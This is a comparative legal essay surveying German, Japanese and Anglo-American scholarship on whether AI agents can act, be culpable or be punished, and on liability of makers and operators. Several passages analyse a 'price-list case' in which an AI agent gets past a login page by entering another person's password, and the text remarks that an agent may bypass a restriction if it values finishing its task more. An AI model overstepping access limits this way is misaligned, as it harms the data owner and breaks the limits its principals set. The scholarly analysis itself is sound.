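Of the requirements for criminal liability, an AI agent most plausibly meets the requirement of an act. Under the older causal theory, any willed bodily movement is an act. The theory excludes only reflexes and cases in which someone uses another person's body as an object, such as by throwing one person at another. A vacuum cleaner is like the thrown person because a human being moves it, but no human being controls a learning robot at every moment. Gleß and Weigend accept that such a robot can act in this limited sense. They are less sure about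 a search engine, which has no body to move.

The stricter finalist theory, which the jurist Hans Welzel championed in the mid-twentieth century, requires an act to express a will directed at a goal. An intelligent agent can choose its own intermediate steps, but it does not set its own goals, and Gleß and Weigend see no sign that it knows what it is doing or how this affects other people. They conclude that whether a machine can act depends on how much self-awareness the definition of "act" requires.

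Other German scholars stop at the question of whether a machine can act, and so never reach culpability. Kızılırmak's University of Würzburg dissertation, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports the prevailing German view that only natural persons can act, and concludes that robots cannot. If an owner sets a dog on a victim, a court examines what the owner did, not what the dog did. If a wild animal attacks of its own accord, there is no act for criminal law to examine.

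Gleß and Weigend also consider culpability. No machine could meet the formula of 1952, because people regard a machine as a device that carries out tasks, not as a being with a disposition to moral self-determination. But Gleß and Weigend do not want to rely on that formula alone. Brain researchers have challenged the belief in free will on which it rests, and many criminal lawyers had already accepted that a verdict of culpability expresses what society expects of people, not what happened in their neurons. On this functional theory, society assigns culpability as a status and might one day assign it to a machine.

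Even then, they argue, society cannot assign it to just anything without undermining criminal law. At a minimum, society must require that the offender can judge itself and its earlier decisions by an ethical standard, or in everyday language, have a good or bad conscience. An offender without that ability cannot answer a reproach, so ethical dialogue with it is impossible. The state may restrain such a being, as it restrains a wild animal or a person with severe delusions, but it may not punish it.

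Gleß and Weigend give the example of a delivery drone that must bring a parcel by five o'clock without flying low over hospitals. To arrive in time, it flies low over two, receives a large number of penalty points, and takes a longer route next time. They think a court could blame the drone only if the points had the same function for it as self-criticism has for a human being. They do not rule this out for later machines, but when they wrote, they thought such programming was a long way off because nobody had found a good way to turn ethical decisions into formal rules.

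Sentencing a machine would raise the same difficulty. The operator or an insurance fund would have to pay any fine. Destroying or completely reprogramming the machine looks from outside like a death penalty, but a machine without a will to live does not suffer it as a person would. Only human onlookers, not the machine, can understand the destruction as a reproach.

Gleß and Weigend make this denial conditional. They write that they are describing the technology of their time and the traditional German idea of a person, and that lawyers would have to reopen the question if machines developed an awareness of themselves and of the law. Some of their evidence is now dated. They opened with the wife of a former German president, who sued Google because its search box completed her name with words such as "escort service". They wrote that if Google had blocked that term and "prostitution", the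 system would not have inferred that "call girl" should be blocked too. A present-day language model makes that inference easily, and it will also discuss at length whether something it did was wrong.

The test of ethical dialogue is therefore harder to apply than it was in 2014. Some machines already come close to passing it if a fitting answer to a reproach is enough. If the machine must also really judge itself, someone has to show that it does, and nobody knows how. Courts do not face this problem with human defendants, because German law presumes that adults are capable of culpability, with exceptions such as serious mental illness. The majority view depends on not extending that presumption to machines.

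### The electronic person

The "electronic persons" that Liu Xianquan cites go back to 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for advanced autonomous robots. The proposal belongs to civil law, where the main question is who pays for the damage.

Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* ("Robots as Legal Subjects"), describe two legal gaps that an electronic person could fill. One arises in high-frequency trading, where an algorithm decides when and how much to buy, although the German Civil Code assumes that a declaration of intent can be traced to a human being. If the machine were a legal subject, the declaration would be its own. The other arises when an autonomous robot causes harm. The victim may be unable to show that the user was at fault, since the user had no control over the robot, and lawyers dispute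 whether product liability covers pure software. An electronic person would pay compensation from compulsory insurance or a fund to which producers and operators contribute.

Forster and Rieder would add a third category of person to the Civil Code, alongside natural and legal persons. Robots would have only the rights and duties that commerce requires, because full equality would raise absurd questions, such as whether a robot may marry or inherit. They also report practical objections, for instance that an AI can be hard to locate and that a fund may become insolvent.

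According to Kızılırmak, 285 signatories backed an open letter against the proposal, accusing the Parliament of overestimating robots and following science fiction. The EU's expert group on AI did not support the proposal either, and it has not led to any legislation. Civil lawyers could also reach much the same result by making owners or producers strictly liable.

Criminal lawyers had a further reason to object. A civil court can order an electronic person to pay without asking whether it deserves blame, because the aim is to compensate the victim. Creating a defendant so that victims have someone to sue would not help a criminal court, which must establish blame. Kızılırmak points out that software is also an odd defendant because people can copy, divide and merge it. If an operator runs a thousand copies of a program and one commits the prohibited act, a prosecutor would have to decide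 whether the offender is that copy, all of them, or the model from which they came.

Gless expects civil and criminal law to treat the status of machines differently. Civil lawyers could choose whatever status gives producers, buyers and users the right incentives. Criminal law would probably require a general ability, not one confined to a single task, to recognise prohibitions on the basis of ethical self-reflection. She also prints a provision that the legal philosopher Kurt Seelmann once drafted, not entirely in earnest, only for cases where no human being or company is answerable for the offence. It would put an electronic person in an electronic pillory for life or, in minor cases, cut off its power for up to a week. His definition of an electronic person combines Kant's vocabulary with a phrase from the Christian creed, "made, not begotten".

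### Arguments for culpable machines

Until about 2014, writers who asked whether a machine could be culpable mostly treated the question as a thought experiment. Nezu (根津, 2022), in *AI責任肯定論の動向* ("Trends in Arguments for AI Culpability"), a Japanese survey that translates long passages from the German authors, finds that from 2016 more and more of them argued seriously that a machine could be. Those who argue this are still a minority and do not share one theory.

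Eric Hilgendorf of Würzburg asked in 2012 whether robots can act culpably. According to Kızılırmak, he thought that once a legal system accepted that non-human actors could be liable, it would not be especially hard to include robots. He has since written that robots remain things despite their technical autonomy, and that lawmakers can close gaps in civil liability by extending strict liability instead of creating a new kind of person. These views are compatible, because a legislature may be able to make robots liable and still have no good reason to do so.

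Kai Cornelius (2020) accepts that German lawyers derive culpability from human dignity and therefore deny it to animals, robots and companies. But he points out that many other countries convict companies and that German lawyers are debating whether to follow them. If Germany did, it would have to loosen the tie between culpability and human dignity, which would loosen it for AI as well. He does not think the Constitutional Court has ruled this out, since he reads its Lisbon judgment as dealing only with the responsibility of individual human beings.

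Cornelius sees no need to punish today's systems. He thinks punishing an AI would make sense only if it led that AI to avoid the same conduct and similar systems to change theirs. Nezu calls the comparison with corporate liability realistic but says it shows only that not being human is not enough to exclude a defendant. It does not show that an AI is culpable, and a country could consistently convict companies and still exempt machines.

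Karsten Gaede makes a more ambitious case, using Kant to argue against the majority. He suspects that the only reason to deny rights to a self-conscious, autonomous AI would be prejudice in favour of the human species. One objection is that an AI must remain a tool because people made it. Gaede replies that parents make children too, and nobody concludes that children exist to serve their parents. Another objection is that human beings come about naturally. But Germans recognise the full dignity of people conceived in a laboratory, and the fact that something has always been so does not show that it ought to be.

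Gaede also argues that Kant never limited his theory to human beings. Kant imagined inhabitants of other planets and designed his moral order for every rational being, with humanity as only one example. Gaede concludes that a strong AI which can recognise and respect the reason of others has a claim to be a legal subject. This claim brings duties, and an AI that broke them could commit a wrong. Drawing on Hegel, he sees punishment as the way a community contradicts the offender and restores the law the offender denied.

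This kind of punishment presupposes that the offender understands the contradiction, so Gaede requires that the AI be able to understand why it has come into conflict with the law and to take in the reproach. He suggests cutting its network connections or limiting its movement, but has serious doubts about applying criminal law to something that may not suffer. He is sceptical of reprogramming, which he thinks only a purely functional view of criminal law could justify.

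Gaede and the majority thus apply nearly the same test. Gleß and Weigend also make punishment depend on whether the offender can judge itself and understand a reproach. They differ from Gaede mostly in emphasis, stressing that no machine passes the test, while he stresses that it would be unjust to exclude one that did. Neither view would allow a German court to punish an AI agent today.

In a 2020 article, Lasse Quarck dropped that test and reached a bolder conclusion. He argued from the purposes of punishment that the state must be able to hold someone responsible for a harm, because citizens lose trust in the law if it does not respond. He also argued that nobody can prove free will even in humans, who merely assume it in one another. He inferred that society assigns culpability to settle conflicts and can assign it to an AI. He recommended reprogramming as a very effective penalty, since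 it could correct many connected machines at once.

### Two dissertations and their reviewers

Quarck has since changed the argument. In his prize-winning Kiel dissertation on AI in criminal law doctrine (2025), he asks whether a machine could meet each of the ordinary conditions of an offence. Spilgies (2026) follows the dissertation step by step in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a long review in the criminal policy journal KriPoZ.

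Quarck starts with harm for which no human being is liable. Makers, programmers and users can rely on permitted risk, the doctrine that harm from a socially accepted activity carried out with due care is not criminal. He considers it intolerable that nobody should answer for such harm. He also argues that a strong AI can act, because an observer can ascribe a will to anything that pursues goals, much as judges infer a defendant's intent from outward signs.

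Quarck gives up the functional theory of culpability and returns to a weakened form of the traditional one. He requires only that the actor experience itself as free and that freedom be at least possible. A machine whose behaviour is demonstrably determined cannot be culpable on this view, so he assumes that autonomous robots are not determined. He also wants parliament to create the status of electronic person, either in the Criminal Code or in a separate code for AI.

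Spilgies criticises Quarck severely, mainly for never deciding whether terms such as intelligence, intent and culpability describe something inside the actor or express a judgement by observers. For example, Quarck writes that society ascribes intelligence, but then leaves it to a panel of experts to determine when an AI counts as strong. Spilgies argues that if observers create the property, the panel has nothing to discover.

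Spilgies also thinks Quarck assumes the need for punishment that he set out to prove. Citizens lose trust in a norm only if they see the offender as someone capable of defying it. They do not see robots this way, so a robot's misconduct need not damage the norm. By Quarck's reasoning, one could equally demand punishment for small children. The objection is strong, but it depends on public attitudes, which could change as people live and work with AI agents.

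Spilgies also criticises Quarck for being inconsistent about control. Quarck trusts programmers to prevent a catastrophe, calls AI unpredictable when arguing that there is a liability gap, and then trusts programmers again when he recommends reprogramming as a penalty. Spilgies adds that an unpredictable AI cannot be reprogrammed. That goes too far, since developers routinely retrain models whose individual answers they cannot predict. The weaker part of Quarck's case is his assumption that robots are undetermined. A program's output follows from its input, its settings and perhaps some random numbers, which do not give it free will.

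In the last pages of the book, Quarck himself wonders whether a sanction against an AI would be punishment. He reasons that an AI is not an equal member of society, so its breach of the rules and the resulting reproach weigh less. He suggests that the law might instead use preventive measures or a new kind of sanction. Spilgies calls this the book's central contradiction and concludes that the book does not live up to its distinctions.

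Lisa Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Machine Criminal Law", 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. According to Schiemann's KriPoZ review, *Lisa Möllenbeck* (2026), Möllenbeck finds good reasons to equate some AI activity with human action. But she thinks machines are still too different from people to bear criminal responsibility, so an AI cannot itself commit an offence. Prosecutors will also struggle to prove negligence, because it is often impossible to foresee what an AI will do. That leaves what she calls a retribution gap, since people want someone punished for the harm.

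Möllenbeck reviews the purposes of punishment and finds that only one applies to machines, that of influencing how the individual AI behaves. She therefore proposes reprogramming, which the state would either carry out itself or order the programmer or manufacturer to carry out. Because criminal law should be the last resort, she classifies this as a kind of state disciplinary law rather than punishment.

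Schiemann doubts that people feel a need to punish AI, and notes that Möllenbeck gives no technical support for the claim that sanctions would change its behaviour. She also finds disciplinary law a poor fit because it protects institutions such as the civil service against breaches of duty by their own members, and an AI belongs to no such institution. She would prefer a form of liability law that gives the state powers of control. Still, she credits Möllenbeck with going beyond a flat denial and calls the work a good foundation for later research.

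Both dissertations thus lead towards a measure that removes a danger without blaming anyone, much as Liu Renwen proposes in China. Gleß and Weigend would probably not object, since they compare the agent to a wild animal that the state may control.

### Why the majority resists

Spilgies lists six monographs from 2021 to 2025 that reject criminal liability for AI, both under present law and as a reform. One reason for the resistance is human dignity. Forster and Rieder expect critics to see any extension of legal personality to machines as a step towards "posthumanism", in which human beings lose their special place in the law. In criminal law, the concern is more specifically about the culpability principle, which obliges judges to treat a defendant as someone who could have chosen otherwise. If judges also called programs culpable when they merely need correction, the word might come to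 mean less when applied to people.

That danger is hard to measure. Quarck points to Austria, which introduced criminal liability for companies without, in his view, harming the rest of its criminal law. But companies, unlike machines, are made up of people. Gaede argues that dignity can also count on the other side, if a machine ever has the qualities that lead people to value one another's dignity.

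German lawyers also accept that criminal law is a last resort, to be used only where milder means fail, and this principle matters just as much. Spilgies recalls a tradition at Quarck's own university, going back to the criminologist Joachim Hellmer, of looking for alternatives to punishment. For harm by AI he mentions technical compliance and restorative models, in which those involved try to repair the damage. He accuses Quarck of professing the principle of last resort and then turning to punishment anyway. The strongest support for the majority on this point is that neither dissertation identifies a task that only punishment could perform.

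Kızılırmak worries that people would hide behind a culpable machine, a worry also raised in China. German doctrine gives this some support, because if a machine's decision counted as the free act of a third party, it could break the link between the operator's carelessness and the victim's injury. Gleß and Weigend would allow this only if the machine itself could be punished, because otherwise even the gravest harm might have no consequences under criminal law.

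### Limited liability for makers and operators

Most German scholars prefer to hold the people behind the machine liable. Where none of those people wanted the harm, the majority relies on negligence, with limits.

Gleß and Weigend argue that makers cannot escape liability for negligence by saying that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. They compare this defence to that of a zoo director who sets a tiger free and then pleads that wild animals are unpredictable. But they also think this liability needs limits. If makers must expect anything, every injury becomes foreseeable, and they might have to stop producing learning machines altogether, which would deprive society of inventions it wants.

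Gleß and Weigend therefore use the duty of care to limit makers' criminal liability. Makers must build and test a system to the current state of science and technology, warn users, monitor the product after its sale and recall it if serious faults appear. The care required depends on the system's benefits and dangers. Gleß and Weigend would let a maker sell a well-tested self-driving car even if it had on rare occasions stopped abruptly in an unplanned situation, but they would be stricter with toys and combat drones. If a system still causes harm despite this care, they would not punish the maker. They would regard the injured as victims of non-human behaviour, whom insurance or strict civil liability could compensate.

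Under this solution, society would openly accept a small responsibility gap. Gleß and Weigend would like parliament or the government to set the limits of acceptable risk for each type of system, so that elected politicians make the choice and manufacturers know what risk the law allows. Negligence liability does not cover the price-list case, however, because German law does not punish negligent access to data.

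## Japan: German doctrine, and proposals to change how accidents are prosecuted

Japanese criminal lawyers use the same three-step analysis as German ones, and many of them first met the question of whether machines can be culpable in German articles. A research team at Chiba University called "Robots and Criminal Law" published accounts of the leading German articles in Japanese. But Japan, unlike Germany, convicts companies, and its prosecutors may drop a case they could win, which German prosecutors generally may not. Some Japanese scholars have therefore also asked what prosecutors should do after an accident for which nobody clearly deserves punishment.

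The usual example is a car accident. Kawaguchi (川口, 2022), in *ロボット・AIに対する刑罰をめぐる最近の議論* ("Recent Debates on Punishing Robots and AI"), retells a version by Nezu Koki. A customer is test-driving a car with a salesman when the car in front stops without warning. The customer has kept a safe distance, but no human could react in time. The automatic brakes should still prevent a collision, but they fail for an unknown reason, and the crash injures a couple in the other car. The customer did nothing wrong, and nobody can prove a mistake by the maker or the seller.

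### Nezu's three camps

Nezu first surveyed the debate in *ロボットの処罰可能性を巡る議論の現状について* ("The Current Debate on Whether Robots Can Be Punished", 2017), when the Japanese government was considering a partial introduction of fully self-driving cars in 2020 and general sale in 2025. Nezu sorted mainly German authors into three camps. Hilgendorf represented the affirmative camp. The negative camp included Gleß, Weigend and Jan Joerden, who thinks that a robot may one day seem to have free will but not the freedom to decide for or against the law. The intermediate camp would give robots a limited legal status, chiefly so that they can pay compensation, but would not punish them.

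Nezu noticed that none of these authors based their denial of culpability on a robot's lack of free will. He attributed this to the widely accepted view that free will is a legal fiction even in humans. They therefore had to name some other missing quality, such as the ability to reflect morally, and they seldom explained which requirement of culpability it belonged to.

Nezu himself concluded in 2017 that a robot could count as an actor but that punishing it would achieve nothing. Prison is unpleasant for people partly because they grow old there, and a robot has no lifespan. Destroying its body means little if the owner can download the same data into another one. Reprogramming works, but the correction has to reach every machine with the same program, including those that have harmed nobody. He cites the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom punishment falls on an offender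 because of an offence, so a software update for a whole product line does not qualify.

Treating a robot as an actor would matter legally even if the robot were not punished. If a robot carelessly injured someone, the law could attribute the injury to the robot rather than to its maker. If a criminal reprogrammed a robot to attack people, the law could treat the criminal as committing an offence through another.

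### Can a machine act?

Hihara Takuya (日原, 2022) thinks that Nezu and others pass too quickly over whether AI can perform an act. In *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）* ("Criminal Law Problems in the Use of AI"), he observes that scholars have examined the culpability and punishment of AI in detail but have written very little on this question. Following the German author Anna Lohmann, he tests AI against four theories of action.

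Hihara argues that, under the causal theory, a robot that stretches out its arm has not itself decided to do so, because its algorithm has calculated that the moment requires it. Learning gives the machine more data but does not detach it from its programming. A machine does not meet the finalist theory's test because people must supply its goals. On the social theory, he sees no agreement yet that a machine's behavior has social significance. Under the personal theory, an act expresses the actor's personality, which leads back to the will.

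Hihara finds support in a 1962 decision of the Osaka District Court, which held that outward behavior is an act only if the person's will controls it. Two years later, the appeal court accepted that the defendant had acted but held that he lacked the capacity for culpability. The same mental condition thus excluded an act in one court and culpability in the other, depending on whether the court treated the will as part of the act or of culpability.

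Hihara concludes that recognising AI as an actor is very difficult, and he repeated the argument in his 2023 doctoral thesis at Ritsumeikan University. His contrast between the robot and its algorithm is weak, because a robot has no self apart from its program for the algorithm to overrule. One could equally say that a person's brain, and not the person, decided to stretch out an arm. His point about goals is stronger. The agent in the price-list case found its own way past the login page, but the employee had told it what to look for. A finalist could therefore deny that the agent acted, while Wu in China, who relies on the social theory, could say that it did.

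### Does denial rest on determinism?

By 2022 Nezu was studying the scholars who affirm AI culpability, and he criticized each of them. In *AI責任肯定論の動向*, he objects that Gaede gives autonomous machines too high a status for people to use them. If a self-driving car were a rational being in Kant's sense, its owner would wrong it by treating it as a means of transport, and would have to respect its refusal to drive because it was tired. Against Quarck's early article, he argues that reprogramming a human being would amount to brainwashing.

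Nezu has more difficulty answering Gabriel Hallevy, who works with Anglo-American concepts. Courts cannot look into a human mind, so they infer intent from what the defendant did and must have expected. Hallevy argues that machines meet the same tests, and that a machine's records make its knowledge easier to prove than a person's. Nezu warns that rejecting this argument also casts doubt on the tests courts use for people. But he thinks such arguments show only that reasoning about humans may carry over to AI, and that their proponents still have to show what the law would gain.

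Nezu's doctoral thesis at Chuo University, *AIの刑事責任* ("The Criminal Responsibility of AI"), examines why those who deny AI culpability and those who affirm it fail to address each other's arguments. He concludes that both avoid the problem of determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event, including every decision. Those who deny AI culpability would like to say that a program has no free will, but they hesitate because someone may answer that brain research has cast doubt on human free will too, and their argument would then rule out all culpability. Those who affirm it avoid the subject because they would have to prove that free will exists. On Nezu's reading, talk of moral reflection or of responding to norms is a roundabout way of saying that AI has no free will.

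Nezu therefore restates the denial as an argument he can test. AI is only a collection of programs, so its decisions are determined. An actor whose decisions are determined could not have done otherwise, and so is not culpable. He accepts the premise about programs for the sake of argument and disputes the last step with compatibilism, the view that responsibility can exist even if determinism is true.

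He takes one argument from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. People resent injuries and feel grateful for kindness, and the practice of holding one another responsible is closely connected with these reactions. Strawson thinks the reactions would not change if determinism turned out to be true.

The other argument comes from Harry Frankfurt and from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Suppose that B has decided to kill C. A, who also wants C dead, threatens B so terribly that B would have given in if he had wavered. B never wavers and kills C as planned, uninfluenced by the threat. B could not have avoided the killing, yet few people would excuse him, because the act was his own. If that is right, being unable to do otherwise does not by itself rule out culpability in a human or a machine.

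Nezu shows that "it only follows its program" is an incomplete argument, but the example also sets a condition that a machine must meet. The killing is B's own because he wanted it and controlled what he did. Blaming the agent that entered another person's password would require explaining what makes the intrusion the agent's own, when the purpose came from the employee and the agent's dispositions came from a developer's training. Gleß and Weigend's objection also goes beyond determinism, because two beings could both be fully determined and only one of them might be able to judge its own conduct.

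Nezu partly answers this by pointing to the prevailing Japanese doctrine, under which culpability is legal blame, not moral blame. It depends on whether offenders recognised the prohibition and could have obeyed it, and someone who obeys only to avoid punishment satisfies the law completely. On that doctrine, requiring moral reflection from a machine demands more than the law requires of people. Nezu thinks AI has exposed a problem in the doctrine itself. Because he wants to use machine culpability as a fiction, he needs only the idea not to be absurd, and he does not claim to have proved it.

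### A fiction to protect makers and users

The fiction is meant to deal with the responsibility gap. Nezu distinguishes the difficulty of predicting what a learning system will do from the difficulty of finding out afterwards why it did it. People often conflate the two when they call AI a black box. Japanese negligence law can largely handle the problem of prediction, because the courts require only that defendants could have foreseen the basic course of events. A programmer therefore does not escape liability merely because one step in the causal chain was obscure.

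Nezu compares the second difficulty to a textbook case in which two workers carelessly throw tiles off a roof, one tile hits a passer-by, and nobody can tell who threw it. To convict either worker, a court has to decide whether it may treat them as joint offenders. A more refined standard of care does not settle who shares liability.

Nezu considers four ways of closing the gap. Courts could extend negligence, or parliament could name in advance a person to be held responsible for the machine. He rejects both because they place a new burden on people who use AI to relieve themselves of one. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, might face a higher risk of punishment than if he had driven himself. A third way is for society as a whole to accept the drawbacks of a new technology along with its benefits. Nezu likes the idea but thinks it gives courts no rule to apply.

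He therefore proposes the fourth, in which the law treats the AI as a third party whose free act breaks the chain of attribution. The AI's culpability would then shield makers and users from punishment for what they could not control. In the test-drive case, the law would attribute the injuries to the braking system. Nobody would punish the system, because culpability is necessary for punishment but does not require it.

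Gleß and Weigend reach almost the opposite result, since they would let a machine's decision break the chain only if the state could punish the machine. Kawaguchi also objects to Nezu's solution. He doubts that culpability without a sanction is a concept of criminal law at all, or that victims would accept it. Like Hihara, he worries that people could escape liability by blaming the machine, a common concern in China and Germany, although Nezu would still punish those whose mistakes a court can prove. If no human was at fault, Kawaguchi would treat the harm as a permitted risk.

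Neither Nezu nor Kawaguchi would punish anyone in the test-drive case. Kawaguchi's approach has the advantage of requiring the court to ask first whether the people involved took due care. Under the fiction, a court might name the machine as the cause without looking further.

### Punishment or security measure

Other Japanese scholars want real sanctions against machines, or at least think them possible. Kawaguchi divides the Japanese views, like the German ones, into affirmative, negative and intermediate.

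Imai Takeyoshi argues that AI itself could be criminally liable. He starts from the view that criminal law exists to prevent harm to protected interests. In his account, anything that can harm people's important interests, has a duty not to, and is able to fulfil that duty can be a member of society, whether or not it is human. The law can call the source of that ability free will. Imai expects AI to qualify as it learns more independently and copes better with unforeseen situations. The punishment would be to alter the algorithm that contributed to the harm, which he describes as rehabilitation because the AI could then return to use. He also suggests holding the trial on the internet.

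Fukamachi Shinya would reject criminal liability for AI unless people came to regard AI as a truly equal member of society. He accepts that the state may need to destroy a dangerous AI or delete its program, but argues that it can do so through a security measure, which is based on the danger the AI poses and doesn't require asking whether the AI is a person or culpable. He therefore sees little point in discussing whether AI can be punished.

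A philosophical essay by Sato Hideaki (佐藤英明), *人工知能の罪* ("The Guilt of AI"), sets out the resulting objection to Imai. A sanction that serves only to prevent further harm and expresses no blame is a security measure, even if it is called punishment. Nezu makes the same point about Hallevy, who justifies sanctions against machines on grounds of reform and incapacitation.

A security measure depends on danger rather than guilt, so the state could apply it to every car with the faulty software, including cars that had not hit anyone. This avoids the problem of innocent machines, which made Nezu doubt reprogramming as a punishment. But confiscation under Japan's Penal Code requires a crime, so correcting a whole fleet after a blameless accident would need another legal basis.

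Matsumiya Takaaki disputes Imai's premise that criminal law exists simply to protect interests. If it did, he argues, preventing earthquakes would be one of its tasks. He thinks lawyers should first establish what criminal law actually does in society, and then ask whether punishing AI could do the same. He also sees a dilemma in the idea of a culpable machine. If developers give an AI the moral ability of a normal person and make obedience to the law its strongest motive, it will always choose as the law expects, and there will be nothing to blame it for if harm still results. An AI could deserve blame only if its makers had given it something like human desires, perhaps to survive and to have descendants, and had left it able to become corrupt. Matsumiya thinks nobody has a realistic reason to build such an AI.

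He allows an exception if later learning weakens the AI's respect for the law, but this exception may be wider than he supposes. Developers train a learning system towards lawful conduct, but they cannot make obedience a fixed rule that always prevails. An agent with no fear of death could still bypass a login page if it valued finishing its task more than respecting the restriction.

In a 2021 article that also appeared in Chinese, as *有關自動駕駛的刑事法諸問題* ("Criminal Law Problems of Automated Driving"), Matsumiya argues that the law must make AI the equal of natural persons before AI can bear criminal liability. This goes further than Imai's proposal, under which people could keep owning and using the AI after correcting it. An AI with equal status could presumably refuse to be anyone's property. Few of those who want to punish machines want that, so Matsumiya's condition makes the affirmative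 view much harder to accept.

Kawaguchi holds an intermediate view but bases it on a retributive theory of punishment, following the German scholar Michael Pawlik. In this theory, citizens owe loyalty to a common project of living in peace under law, and punishment is the community's response to a criminal who refuses that loyalty. An AI could be punished in this sense only if it could follow norms as a citizen does, with an autonomy that went beyond carrying out its algorithm. Kawaguchi does not think any AI can do this yet. He also thinks it would be wrong to create such an AI deliberately, because a being with desires would suffer when they went unmet.

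None of this satisfies people who have lost someone in a crash. Sato notes that Japan made its traffic offences harsher in 2001, 2007 and 2013, largely in response to bereaved families and public opinion, and doubts that society would accept deaths caused by self-driving cars as though they were natural disasters. Sato argues that people construct an offender's free will afterwards, so that the search for someone responsible can end, rather than investigators finding it in the offender. On this view, people could do the same for an AI if society came to accept the convention as reasonable.

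### Agreements instead of prosecutions

Inatani Tatsuhiko proposes changing the procedure by borrowing from the United States, where prosecutors make agreements with companies they suspect of crimes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they postpone the charges for a set period while the company keeps certain promises. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they bring no charges. The system's purpose is to reform the company's organisation, and Inatani argues that this makes it suitable for AI, because an AI, like a company, is a non-human thing that people can improve.

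One motive for the proposal is to bring self-driving cars into use. Inatani expects that nobody will develop AI if makers risk punishment for behavior that their systems learned later, and that nobody will buy it if the risk falls on users. If self-driving cars cause fewer accidents than human drivers, he thinks a society could reasonably decide to compensate the victims and punish no one. In an economic analysis of the law, Morita Hatsuru likewise argues that Japan should adopt even imperfect self-driving cars, and accept new kinds of accident, if they prevent more accidents than they cause. The claim that prosecutions would stop development is a prediction based on incentives, and it is more plausible for unforeseeable harm than for harm caused by ordinary carelessness.

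Another motive is to learn from accidents. The maker knows far more about its system than the police, the victims or the court do. A company and engineers facing prosecution have good reason to say as little as possible about what went wrong, while an agreement rewards them for explaining it.

Inatani also thinks that punishing individuals often changes nothing. Someone who behaves reasonably by the standards of a badly organised company may commit an offence, and after the conviction the next person in the job will do the same. He mentions a company that had further quality scandals after a court punished the people responsible for a serious accident.

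In the scheme Hihara describes, a new law would make companies strictly liable under criminal law for accidents involving their AI. If a known risk caused the accident, the company would disclose what it knew and pay compensation. If the danger had been uncertain, it would also have to cooperate with an accident investigation committee and improve its product and organisation. In return, prosecutors would postpone the charges. If the company refused to cooperate or broke its promises, prosecutors would take it to court, where it would face a substantial financial penalty, and regulators could withdraw its certification.

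In a published discussion with Inatani, another participant doubted that strict liability fits the traditional idea of punishment. Inatani replied that the culpability principle means very little when the danger lies in a complex system, and that convicting whoever looks blameworthy does not make technology safer. He could also say that the company would in practice be punished for its own fault in refusing to cooperate, even though the formal charge would concern the accident.

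The same participant asked whether individual employees would be free from prosecution. Inatani answered that he would pursue them only where this was effective. That may undermine his aim of obtaining honest accounts, because an engineer who does not know whether prosecutors will consider a case against her effective still has a reason to keep quiet, whatever her employer has promised. His scheme would need clear rules on which statements prosecutors may use against the people who make them.

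Kawaguchi thinks the proposal suits Japan better than Germany because Japanese prosecutors already have discretion over whether to charge, but he wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Inatani himself calls for engineers to take part in the procedure, for published guidelines on charging, and for wider corporate liability. He also wants lawyers to at least partly give up the picture of a human mind controlling passive objects, since people and machines increasingly act together. Kawaguchi and Hihara both think the scheme would be hard to achieve because it requires so many changes, and Hihara returns to the negligence of makers and users.

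The philosophical change seems the least necessary part of the proposal. Prosecutors can promise leniency in return for information, as American prosecutors have done with companies, without deciding whether humans and machines form a single actor. The change in corporate liability is harder to do without, because a company has little reason to bargain unless it fears a conviction.

Matsumiya suggests a more modest link between accident investigation and criminal law. He argues that before self-driving cars go into use, their makers should reduce the probability of unavoidable accidents to a level that society accepts as permitted risk. He also wants lawyers to consider how a system of accident investigation could make criminal liability avoidable. Investigators would then look for the cause of a crash without needing to threaten the company with a strict criminal offence.

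Inatani designed his scheme for accidents with products, and it would not cover every harm an AI causes. In the price-list case, the employer, as a company, commits no offence under Japan's unauthorised access law, so prosecutors would have no charge to postpone.

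## Britain and the United States: liability judged by its costs and benefits

British and American scholars focus more on what anyone would gain by convicting a machine than on whether it could deserve blame. Their law makes this approach easier because it already has strict liability offences, allows corporations to be prosecuted, and has no constitutional rule as strict as the German culpability principle.

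According to Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, nearly everyone accepts that preventing crime is a major part of what justifies punishment, and it is widely agreed that the state may not punish people more than they deserve. That limit protects the person facing punishment, but Abbott and Sarch think it gives no protection to a machine without feelings or interests, because nobody can treat such a machine unjustly. Under the usual theory of punishment, then, much of the argument also becomes a comparison of benefits and costs.

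Some British scholars object to judging criminal liability by its costs and benefits. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that criminal law exists to condemn wrongs. He says a legal system perverts criminal law when it criminalises conduct that nobody even alleges to be wrong.

### Hallevy's three models

The vocabulary of the English-language debate comes from *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) by Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for Australian barristers, ranks his work among the more influential in the field. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy writes that robots did not really differ from screwdrivers, cars or telephones as long as people used them as mere tools. He proposes three models of liability for machines that are more than tools.

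Under the perpetration-via-another model, the machine is an innocent instrument and the person behind it commits the crime. An adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs is guilty of the delivery, and the child is not. Hallevy applies the same reasoning to someone who programs or instructs an AI to break the law. In the price-list case, the model covers an employee who wanted the break-in but not one who only wanted the price list.

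The natural-probable-consequence model covers offences that a person did not plan but should have foreseen. Hallevy applies it to two situations. In the first, a programmer or user is merely careless, for example by letting an AI run a factory press without testing whether it stops when someone comes near. In the second, someone uses an AI for one crime and it commits another, as when a thief sends a program to empty bank accounts and it foreseeably destroys the customers' records as well. Abbott and Sarch find the label odd, because the American doctrine of that name makes someone who helps another person commit a crime liable for a further crime which that person commits.

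English law is narrower here. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing a companion's further crime is only evidence of an intention to assist it. A programmer or user can still be guilty of some offences through carelessness, such as manslaughter in extreme cases, but carelessness is not enough for unauthorised access to a computer in either country.

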